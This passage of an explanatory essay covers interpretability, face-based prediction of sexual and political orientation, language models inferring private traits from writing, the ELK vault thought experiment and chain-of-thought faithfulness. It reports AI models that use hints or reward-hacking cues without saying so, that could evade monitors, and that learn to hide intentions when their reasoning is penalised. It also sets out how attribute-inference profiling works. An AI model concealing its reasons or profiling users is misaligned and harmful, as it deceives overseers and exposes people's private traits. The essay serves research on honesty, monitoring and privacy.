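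The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because nobody can assign Alzheimer's at random. In a randomised trial of lithium, chance decides who receives the drug, so a clear difference in outcomes is good evidence that the drug works. But if memory clinics generally process blood more slowly than the centres that recruit healthy volunteers, a diagnostic model could rely on the effects of that delay rather than signs of the disease, and pass validation at many sites. Researchers can still randomise which patients get the test and see who does better, as London recommends, but such trials are slow and come late in development.

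Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar position in 2021. They argue that a doctor can justifiably trust a model's output if the process that produces it is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, checks that results hold when conditions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They doubt that transparency can justify this trust, because a tool that explains a model must itself be shown to be reliable. Gradient attribution, for example, produces estimates that can be wrong. Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable output doesn't settle what a doctor ought to do.

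By their standard, the fragment-length classifier isn't ready either. It has had only one small validation, and no one has published tests with different tubes or delays. Its accuracy may also vary between groups of patients. A classifier that is right for 90% of people overall may be right for only 60% of those with liver disease, and a doctor needs the figure for patients like the one they are seeing.

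Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, argues that whether a model helps people understand a phenomenon depends less on the model's complexity than on the evidence linking it to the phenomenon. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Dermatologists already know that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so an opaque network that classifies moles can still add to understanding. In the Alzheimer's study, by contrast, the 11 measurements are easy to state, but their link to the disease is uncertain. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that people also need to understand the network itself. This case gives their objection some support, because researchers could not have started to investigate the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's from Pleiades' disease score alone.

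### What a name is good for

The strongest practical defence of interpretability is that clinicians may prefer a model they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, which gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) makes this argument in reply to London, who calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". Because an accurate test helps nobody if doctors ignore it, there is good reason to measure how doctors respond to each kind of model, but this doesn't show that their preference is correct.

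It also matters which model makes the decision. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a paper by Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues, who distinguish interpretable models from explainable ones. An interpretable model makes its decisions with a function that people can follow. An explainable model remains a black box, and a second, simpler function approximates its outputs. Babic and colleagues think the benefits of explainable models are smaller than they seem. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* responds that even an approximation can help doctors understand how a model behaves and make more accurate decisions with it.

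A laboratory could use the fragment-length classifier in place of Pleiades or to explain Pleiades' scores. If the classifier replaced Pleiades, doctors would have an interpretable test, and the relevant AUROC would be the classifier's own, 0.78. If the laboratory used Pleiades and told doctors that it "looks at fragment length", the explanation would be only partial, because methylation and other information may also affect the score. A laboratory report should therefore name the model that produced the score and give that model's accuracy.

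According to Goodfire, Prima Mente wanted to identify the signal because it had to choose which of thousands of possible biomarkers to study in the laboratory and hoped to find drug targets. Validated accuracy could be enough for a diagnostic test, but not for choosing a drug target. If short fragments are only a by-product of inflammation, a drug that changed their length would not help the patient.

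Naming a signal also improves validation, because researchers then know what to vary. Once they know that fragment length matters, they can draw several tubes of blood from the same person, process some at once and others hours later, and see whether the score changes. They can also compare samples taken before and after a meal. A hospital that knows about the signal can use the same tubes and processing times as the validation study, and repeat the tests if either has to change.

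## Private traits from faces and from writing

If Goodfire's researchers are wrong about DNA fragments and Alzheimer's, their announcement will have wasted some of other laboratories' time. An announcement that software can identify gay people from photographs could do far more harm, whether or not it is true. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) reports that at least eight countries allow the death penalty for homosexuality or homosexual acts.

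### Dating photographs and a face-recognition network

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published the best-known study of this kind in 2018. They collected public photographs from a US dating site and, according to the broadcaster KQED, kept 35,326 clear pictures of 14,776 people. All the people were white, and about half were gay.

Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, a publicly available network that had learned to recognise the same person in different photographs, not to detect sexual orientation. It turns each face into 4,096 numbers. They condensed these to 500 and trained a simple classifier, in effect a probe, to predict sexual orientation from them.

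Two other researchers have repeated the study. Leuner used 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Where Do We Come From?*, used about 32,000 photographs of white people on a US dating site. These are the AUROCs for telling gay people from straight people:

| Who or what judged | Photographs per person | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the original study | 1 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
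| Original classifier | 1 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Original classifier | 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Leuner's classifier | 1 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner's classifier | 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Dawei Wang's classifier | all available | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Dawei Wang's classifier | 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Both replications found a signal, but neither matched the original score for men from a single photograph. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman reports a reanalysis by an anonymous psychologist and a collaborator that casts doubt on the original figures. They shuffled the published data, selected photographs again by the same procedure, and got AUROCs below 0.57. Gelman has not checked their work, and the published data contain noise added to protect the participants. Since two researchers found the signal in photographs they had collected themselves, the main open question is how strong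 it is.

### What 0.91 means among 1,000 men

AUROC does not depend on how common a trait is, so a classifier with a high score can still make many mistakes in a population where most men are straight.

In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang imagine 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay, scored by a classifier with an AUROC of 0.91. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay and 53 are straight, so flagging those 100 men would miss 23 gay men.

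That example assumes five photographs of each man. With one photograph, the AUROC is 0.81. If the scores in each group follow bell curves with the same spread, the threshold that flags 100 men flags about 42% of the gay men and 7.6% of the straight men. The 100 flagged men would be about 30 gay men (0.42 × 70) and 70 straight men (0.076 × 930).

Kosinski and Wang answer that 47 in 100 is still nearly seven times better than picking men at random. Police in a repressive state could use such predictions to draw up a list of people to investigate, because they would not need certainty to start watching someone. The errors would do little to protect gay men and would put straight men in danger too.

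The *Author Note* also adds to the confusion about accuracy by accepting a critic's point that calling everyone straight would be right 93% of the time, and so would beat the classifier's 91%. The classifier's 0.91 is an AUROC, not the share of men it classified correctly, and calling everyone straight has an AUROC of only 0.5. Leuner reports that Gelman and two colleagues suggested giving such a classifier a third output for uncertain cases.

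### Glasses, eyeshadow and camera angle

Wang and Kosinski argued that part of the signal was the shape of the face, and linked this to a theory that hormones before birth influence both face shape and sexual orientation. Their preprint claimed "strong support" for this theory, as Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) point out in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*. The *Author Note* now says that the study "is not about sexual orientation or its origins".

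In the best-known criticism, *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and Princeton psychologist Todorov asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about themselves. Gay men and lesbians were more likely to wear glasses, lesbians wore less eyeshadow than straight women, and young straight men had more facial hair than young gay men. The critics also suspected that straight men take selfies from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller.

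They then predicted sexual orientation from the answers alone. Suppose one of two women is a lesbian and the other is straight. Guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and flipping a coin if both or neither wear it, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about things like lipstick, hair length and working outdoors, raised this to 70%. The network had been right 71% of the time from one photograph of each woman.

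This shows that grooming and lifestyle carry enough information to match the network's result for women, but not that the network used them. The critics gave no comparable figure for men, whose photographs the network classified better.

The replications tested some of these explanations. When Leuner used equal numbers of gay and straight men with facial hair, the AUROC was 0.67, almost the same as before, and balancing for glasses gave the same result. The angle of the head was only weakly correlated with sexual orientation, although Leuner had already left out photographs taken from steep angles. The outline of the face alone predicted orientation fairly well in the original study, but it was among the least informative parts of the face in Leuner's data.

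Leuner also shrank each photograph to 25 coloured squares. The AUROC was still 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, so most of the signal remained in pictures too coarse to show a jawline. Dawei Wang reduced each photograph to a single colour, which still predicted orientation better than chance. Gay men's photographs were brighter on average than straight men's, in the background as much as in the face. The lighter skin that Wang and Kosinski had noticed in gay men may therefore come from lighting or photo editing.

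Some of the effects are smaller than Dawei Wang's dissertation suggests. Wang calls the results for photographs blurred to 16 by 16 pixels "huge", but the AUROC for women was 0.62. If the scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to an effect size of about 0.43, which is usually considered small to medium. Twelve measurements of features such as expression, head angle and glasses gave AUROCs of only 0.61 for women and 0.55 for men.

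Presentation and photography clearly account for part of the signal. No one yet knows whether face shape adds anything, because people choose their own dating photographs. Kosinski and Wang reply that the threat to privacy is much the same either way, since many grooming choices are unconscious and hard to change. That is a good argument about privacy, but it doesn't support the theory about hormones.

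### Political views

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used a similar method on photographs of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating site. The AUROC for telling liberals from conservatives was 0.72 among American dating-site users, compared with 0.55 for human judges in earlier studies. Some of the model's accuracy came from demographics, since older people, men and white people in the US are more often conservative. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the AUROC fell by about 0.035 on average.

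Head angle, expression, glasses and facial hair together gave only 0.59. Kosinski concedes that better measurements of such features might explain the whole signal.

Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) found a source that was not on that list, men's shirt collars. For *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, they trained networks on photographs of about 3,300 candidates in Danish local elections. They cropped the pictures closely around the face and made them black and white because Danish parties have their own colours. Heat maps showed that the network for men was using shirt collars. Removing everything except the face lowered its accuracy from 65% to 61%, the same as for women.

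In 2024 Kosinski and colleagues tried to rule out such clues by photographing 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions and without make-up or jewellery. The network's estimates still correlated with political orientation at about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation between people. A signal therefore seems to remain in controlled photographs, but it is too weak to reveal much about any one person. Small differences in how people held their heads could have contributed to the correlation.

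### Traits from ordinary writing

The face studies needed a trained classifier and thousands of labelled photographs. With a language model, it can be enough to ask.

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models comments from 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including location, income, age and sex. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting on the way to work for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre strongly associated with Melbourne. Human annotators who had studied the same profiles supplied the answers used for scoring, so the 85% applies to traits that a careful person could also work out. The models were much faster and cheaper than the annotators, which makes it practical to profile thousands of people.

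Much weaker clues can also identify someone when a model combines them. Suppose 1% of a forum's users live in a certain city, and a comment contains three unrelated clues, each ten times as common among residents as among other users. Together, the clues multiply the odds that the writer lives there by 1,000, which raises the probability from 1% to about 91%. According to *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), modern language models can combine weak signals from across a text in this way.

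Today's models are considerably more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, so they could probably do at least as well on Staab's test when they agree to answer. But newer tests measure different things, and their scores will not be directly comparable:

- *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts Staab's instructions, which present the task as a guessing game and require three guesses. This shows how much an attacker could learn.
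- *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells the model not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the text doesn't support an inference. This is closer to asking what the writer has given away.
- *InferPriv* (2026) tests messages sent by AI assistants. A second model sees only the message and tries to guess a private trait of the person it came from.

The last case is new because the user may not have chosen the revealing words. Suppose an assistant knows from earlier conversations that its user has kidney dialysis three times a week. If it tells a colleague in writing that the user is never free on Monday, Wednesday or Friday afternoons because of a "recurring appointment", the colleague might guess why. *Position* (2025) found that only 5.8% of published work on privacy and language models dealt with indirect inference of this kind.

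### A hidden capability that anyone can use

Clues that a writer probably lives in Melbourne, or is about 60, help a language model predict the next word, so it can learn to pick them up without anyone intending to teach it. Developers have known about this ability at least since Staab's study, and now mainly users are unaware of it. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter usually isn't told that the letter also suggests their age.

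Users can do little to stop a model from inferring private traits from their writing. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that text-cleaning programs remove names and cities but do poorly with indirect clues, such as a landmark that identifies a city. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that leakage can accumulate over repeated conversations, and that the same inferences are central to personalisation. For example, an assistant that infers its user is a beginner can give a simpler explanation, which most people would welcome.

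Developers' published rules deal mostly with what customers do. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit classifying people by personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. This gives the company grounds to close the account of someone who profiles strangers, but it doesn't tell users what the model has inferred about them. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which describes the model's safety testing, says the company trained the model to refuse to guess certain traits from a person's voice. Refusal limits what users can learn by asking, but the model may still represent the information internally, and this may affect its other answers.

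### Publish, publish in part, or withhold?

Kosinski and Wang say they found their results disturbing and spent a long time deciding whether to publish. They argue for publishing because companies and governments already have face recognition and know what it can reveal, while the people at risk do not know this. They also point out that Facebook stopped making "Likes" public by default within weeks of Kosinski showing, in 2013, that Likes reveal private traits. The timing doesn't prove that his paper caused the change, but it suggests how publication can help.

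Publishing probably helped in that case because one company could change one setting. Individuals can do much less with a warning about faces. In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang covered all but a thin border of each photograph and could still predict orientation better than chance. Wang concludes that people cannot protect themselves by masking or blurring their pictures, and that companies and governments should bear the burden of protecting them. The argument for publishing is therefore strongest when the warning is aimed at those who can act on it, such as dating sites that could limit bulk downloads or lawmakers who could ban the practice, as the EU has done for inferring certain sensitive traits from biometric data.

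A second position is to publish the risk but withhold whatever would make an attack easier. Wang and Kosinski did some of this when they left the dating site unnamed and removed some variables from the data they released. Leuner also kept the sources of the photographs secret, and Dawei Wang released code but no data.

Withholding the data's source and adding noise make the findings harder to check. A critic on Gelman's blog, in *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017), called the unnamed source perhaps the biggest fault of the paper. The noise also makes it harder to settle the dispute over the reanalysis. A trusted outside group could reduce these problems by checking the full data in private. The protection is also modest, because the published method consists of a free network and a standard classifier, and Leuner repeated it for a master's degree.

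Alexander Todorov, one of the three critics, gave the best argument for saying nothing. According to Leuner, he argued that even if the algorithms do not work, talking about them may encourage repressive governments to try them. An inaccurate test can still do harm, because a government that believes in it can use it to arrest people. There is already a market for such claims. Andrews and colleagues describe a product offered to defence contractors that supposedly predicts "terrorism", "pedophilia" and "bingo playing".

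Withholding a finding protects people only if others are unlikely to discover it too. In 2018, rediscovery was likely because the tools were free and companies were already selling character assessments based on faces. Silence would also have left those companies' claims unchallenged. Withholding makes more sense when a capability is hard to rediscover and has no defence yet, at least until the people who could build a defence have had time to respond.

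For faces, the second position seems best, but researchers should describe the result more carefully. The 91% figure invited misuse and alarm. Researchers could instead write, "Of 100 men the software flags, about half would be straight, even with five photographs of each." That wording warns gay people of the same danger and also shows officials that the method would wrongly accuse many straight men. Researchers should also leave out biological explanations they haven't tested, because claiming that orientation is visible in the bones of the face makes the software sound more reliable than it is.

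When traits are inferred from writing, there is almost no tool to withhold, because the attack is a paragraph of instructions to a model that is already on sale. Publishing the instructions has helped defenders, who now use them to test whether their protections work. The main gap is in what developers tell users. A notice that a model "may infer personal information" would give users little information, because it is true of every capable language model. A more useful notice would include which traits the model can infer, how often it is right, whether the product stores its guesses, and whether those guesses change its answers. Users should also be able to see and delete stored guesses, since asking the model what it has inferred may not produce an accurate answer.

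## Whether a model can report what it has found

Users would need a developer's notice less if they could ask a model what it had inferred and trust the answer. Most of the networks in the medical cases output only a score, so they can't answer questions. People have learned from such a network, but only after researchers extracted what it had found.

### Chess concepts that had no names

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, without training on any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the program's network nevertheless encodes many ideas that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that human players lack.

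AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred in a position and several that it rated lower, and recorded the network's internal representation after each move. They then looked for a list of numbers *v* for which

*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Here *z*⁺ is the representation in the preferred continuation, *z*⁻ is the representation in a worse one, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If *z*⁺ is (5, 2) and *z*⁻ is (1, 2), the list (1, 0) separates them by 5 to 1 and ignores the second number. The method favours lists with few non-zero entries, and each list it finds is a candidate concept.

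To concentrate on ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the team used positions where two versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. Two filters followed:

1. **Teachability.** The researchers collected other positions that fitted the same list. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of them and tested it on the rest, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
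2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each list from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both filters. The novelty filter only compares games, so a concept could pass even if some grandmasters understood it but rarely had the chance to use it.

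Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
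| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still statistically significant.

It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the researchers acknowledge that the training may simply have prompted players to look for stranger moves. A comparison with random positions could have tested this, but the researchers ran one only for the early version of AlphaZero. The experiment that taught ophthalmologists to tell male from female retinas had a similar gap.

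In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the combination was new to the grandmaster. He solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before training and two of four afterwards.

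The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive aims. That description would fit a great many chess plans, and they concede that it may not capture the concept. Players evidently learned more from the examples than they could have from the description. A developer with an unexplained medical signal could also publish well-chosen examples with the model's scores. Checking an unfamiliar idea would take a doctor much longer, though, because it would mean following patients for years, whereas a chess player can play the position out.

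### Coining words for machine concepts

If no existing word fits what a model has found, people could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models sort things into different categories, and that familiar labels hide this. For example, researchers found a "sentiment neuron", a single number inside a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. That label suggests that the network's category matches ours, and a new word would remind readers that it probably doesn't.

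The term "ECG age" shows the value of this advice. It sounds like a fact about the heart, so a patient would be more likely to misread it than a score with an unfamiliar name.

The proposal also has a technical form, which relies on the fact that a language model turns each word into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers add a new word, freeze the rest of the model, and adjust only the new word's numbers until prompts that contain it produce the desired kind of answer. Most of their examples carry human ideas to the model, such as a minimum length, but one carries an idea from the model to people. They had Google's Gemma model grade its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between high and low grades. When prompts then asked for answers that were "extremely" that word, Gemma graded the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". The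 low-scoring answers included refusals to give a recipe for tiramisu, which gives people some evidence of what Gemma grades down.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in ordinary words may convey the same thing as a coined word, but argue that a short word is easier to reuse and combine, as "house" gives us "houseboat". That is a good reason for researchers to coin words, but a patient who hears only the coined word learns nothing, so a disclosure would still need the longer description.

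The model might supply that description. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained seven new words and asked Gemma what each one meant. To check an answer, they put the description into a prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's normal responses and the word's training examples. For example, Gemma's responses normally averaged 787 words, and the training examples for a word meaning "short" averaged 90, so a description that brought the average down to 90 would close 100% of the gap. Across the seven words, Gemma's long descriptions closed 83% on average, against 92% for the new words themselves. Single-word synonyms did much worse, with the first one Gemma gave closing 25%.

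A description can pass this test and still mislead people. One new word made Gemma give wrong answers. The paper quotes Gemma's description of these answers as lacking "complete, coherent, or meaningful" content, which doesn't mention that they are wrong, yet the long description tested for this word closed 127% of the gap. Gemma also gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model. An English speaker would not expect "lack" to have this effect. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms.

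The researchers knew what all seven words meant before they asked, so they could notice the oddities. If a word stood for an unknown signal in retinal photographs, they might not notice that a fluent description was misleading.

### The diamond in the vault

A model could have all the words it needs and still give a false report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explains why ordinary training may not prevent this. Its example is an AI system that operates the locks and other machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond looks safe.

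Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture in front of the camera, so the video looks fine. The predictor could forecast that video only by somehow representing the picture and the theft, so its internal representations would contain the information that the diamond is gone.

The obvious remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply the training answers for simple cases where they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the room into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that.

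| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Training can use only the first two rows, because nobody could label the third correctly from the video. The reporters give identical answers in those two rows, so training doesn't favor the honest one. If people mislabel a few cases, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

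Christiano and colleagues then try to repair the scheme. Someone could plan a secret theft and label it themselves, which would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could instead imitate a more thorough viewer who checks for every trick a person might think of. AI assistants could teach people new science so that they recognise more tricks, but a reporter could then imitate the best-informed person. Each repair lets people label more facts, but some facts may still be impossible for them to label. Their example is an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through an effect in transistors that no human understands.

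A signal unknown to people is the hardest case because no training answer mentions it, so training does not penalize a reporter for leaving it out. If even one person knew about the signal, that person could write the correct training answer. The problem may also be common, because training a network to predict something can be much easier than working out why the prediction succeeds. Christiano and colleagues give the example of programs that predict how proteins fold.

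This could happen in medicine if developers added a reporter to the knee network and trained it on radiologists' written explanations. Given an X-ray of a painful knee that radiologists grade 0, a human simulator would report no sign of arthritis, as a radiologist would. A direct translator would have to describe something that the training texts have no phrase for. The vault example is easier because "the diamond has gone" is plain English. Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to questions that people can understand.

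One proposal uses pairs of cases that look the same to people. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical camera footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. A human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the footage, has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. Medicine has an advantage because later events can supply labels that no expert could have read from the image. For example, two X-rays might look equally healthy to radiologists, although one patient fell ill a year later. Such labels could train a reporter to flag that something is wrong, but would not teach it to identify what in the image reveals the illness.

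The vault is a worst-case thought experiment. It shows that human-checked training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually does. The general worry has some support from the probes that found correct answers inside language models that had written wrong ones.

### Do language models state the evidence they used?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, seems to provide the disclosure that an X-ray classifier can't. It is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

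Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models report what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the option. Others were presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers. When a model switched to the hinted option, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

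The team also trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose the wrong answer in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six versions of the experiment, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

A model can easily use a simple hint of this kind without writing anything down. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the test in 2025 with clues that took several steps to work out, the written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. This is reassuring about long plans but less so about predictive signals, which resemble the simple hints. A network can pick up race from an X-ray, or a writer's age from a paragraph, in a single pass with no written steps.

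Results from 2026 show that a single percentage can't describe a model's faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on where a cue appears and how it reaches the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that it can also differ between a model's reasoning and its final answer, which matters because many users see only the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which models appeared faithful but left out key factors, so they would still have been hard to monitor.

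*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) distinguishes between leaving something out and explaining it away. It studied tasks in which models were supposed to keep to a source text, even one that took an opposing view. On opposing sources, 65% of the reasoning from a Claude Sonnet model argued against the source, for instance by calling it misinformation, before the model gave an answer that departed from it. OpenAI's GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure and never mentioning the departure. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful in 81% of cases. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The two patterns still call for different checks, because a reader can spot and dispute a bad argument but has nothing to dispute when the reasoning omits the departure.

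The chain of thought is less dependable in some ways in newer models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what the leading developers disclose. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought, and said the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less of it in its more powerful models. Davies and Bearman also cite more encouraging evidence from Mayne and colleagues, whose outside evaluation of 18 leading models found that models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do.

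### No words, no access, or no mention

A model may fail to report a signal because it has no words for the signal, has no access to the process that used the signal, or leaves out something it could have reported.

A model may be unable to report what it has found because it lacks the words, and AlphaZero is the clearest case of this. It may also lack access to its own computation, which is easiest to see in arithmetic. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model said it had carried the 1. It had the words to describe its method, but it gave the explanation people usually give, much as a human simulator would.

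Models may have a little access to their internal states. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, Jack Lindsey added the pattern for a particular concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Even under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, which is far too unreliable for a disclosure.

In the hint experiments, the hint was an English sentence in the prompt, so the model had the words to report it. The low reporting rates could therefore come from lack of access or from omission, and the experiments don't show which. One test would be to ask the model directly which clues it used and reward correct answers. If it soon learned to name them, it had probably been leaving them out, but if it couldn't learn, lack of access would be the more likely explanation.

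| Failure | Remedy with some evidence behind it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| No words | Teach people with examples, or coin a word and check the model's description of it | A coined word for a medical signal that nobody understands |
| No access | Examine the model from outside with removal tests, counterfactual images or sparse autoencoders | A reporter that is honest about facts people cannot check |
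| No mention | Train the model to state its evidence | Whether such training carries over to signals its trainers don't know about |

Asking a model to be more honest would not fix the first two failures, but training can reduce omissions. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2025) taught a model to mention misleading cues before it went through training that rewarded exploiting them. After both stages, 6% of its answers exploited a cue without saying so, compared with 88% without the first stage. But the researchers had chosen the cues, so they could check every admission. As in the vault example, trainers can't tell a complete answer from an incomplete one when nobody has noticed the signal.

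Some training makes omission worse. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than its predecessors could. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding so far comes mostly from tests in which the models were told to do so.

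Outsiders therefore need tests that don't rely on taking the text at its word. Davies and Bearman recommend a different kind for each way in which a chain of thought can mislead:

- To catch a justification invented after the fact, testers add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- To find out whether the written steps matter, they alter or delete some and see whether performance falls.
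- To look for hidden codes, they reword the text without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was carrying information.

No leading developer reports all three. Davies and Bearman also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw chain of thought, because nobody can repeat these tests using only a summary.

A model's own account can still suggest useful hypotheses. A hospital could ask a language model for suggestions and test them on new patients, as Delavari and colleagues did with the ideas they took from altered retinal photographs. Anyone giving an explanation to a doctor or patient should say whether it comes from such a test or only from the model's description of itself.

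## When the law treats a predictive signal as discrimination

A company can use a predictive signal that neither its staff nor its model can explain. If the signal correlates with race or sex, the company may be breaking the law, depending on how the law defines discrimination.

US law recognises two main forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, and it generally requires intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms one group without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where a power company had required a high-school diploma and certain test scores. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that either was related to the work. An employer can defend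 such a practice as necessary for the job, but still loses if a less harmful alternative would have worked as well.

Intent is hard to prove. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker must have acted at least partly because of the harm to the group, not merely in spite of it. If a hospital knows its X-ray model misses more illness in Black patients but keeps using it because it is cheap, that would probably not count as intentional discrimination under this standard. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but neither requires intent.

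### What makes a proxy discriminatory

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a special case of disparate impact in which a practice is useful to a company at least partly because of its link with a protected group.

Their example is a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so membership correlates with genetic risk and therefore with claims. The insurer is discriminating by proxy against people with a genetic risk, even if it doesn't know why membership predicts claims.

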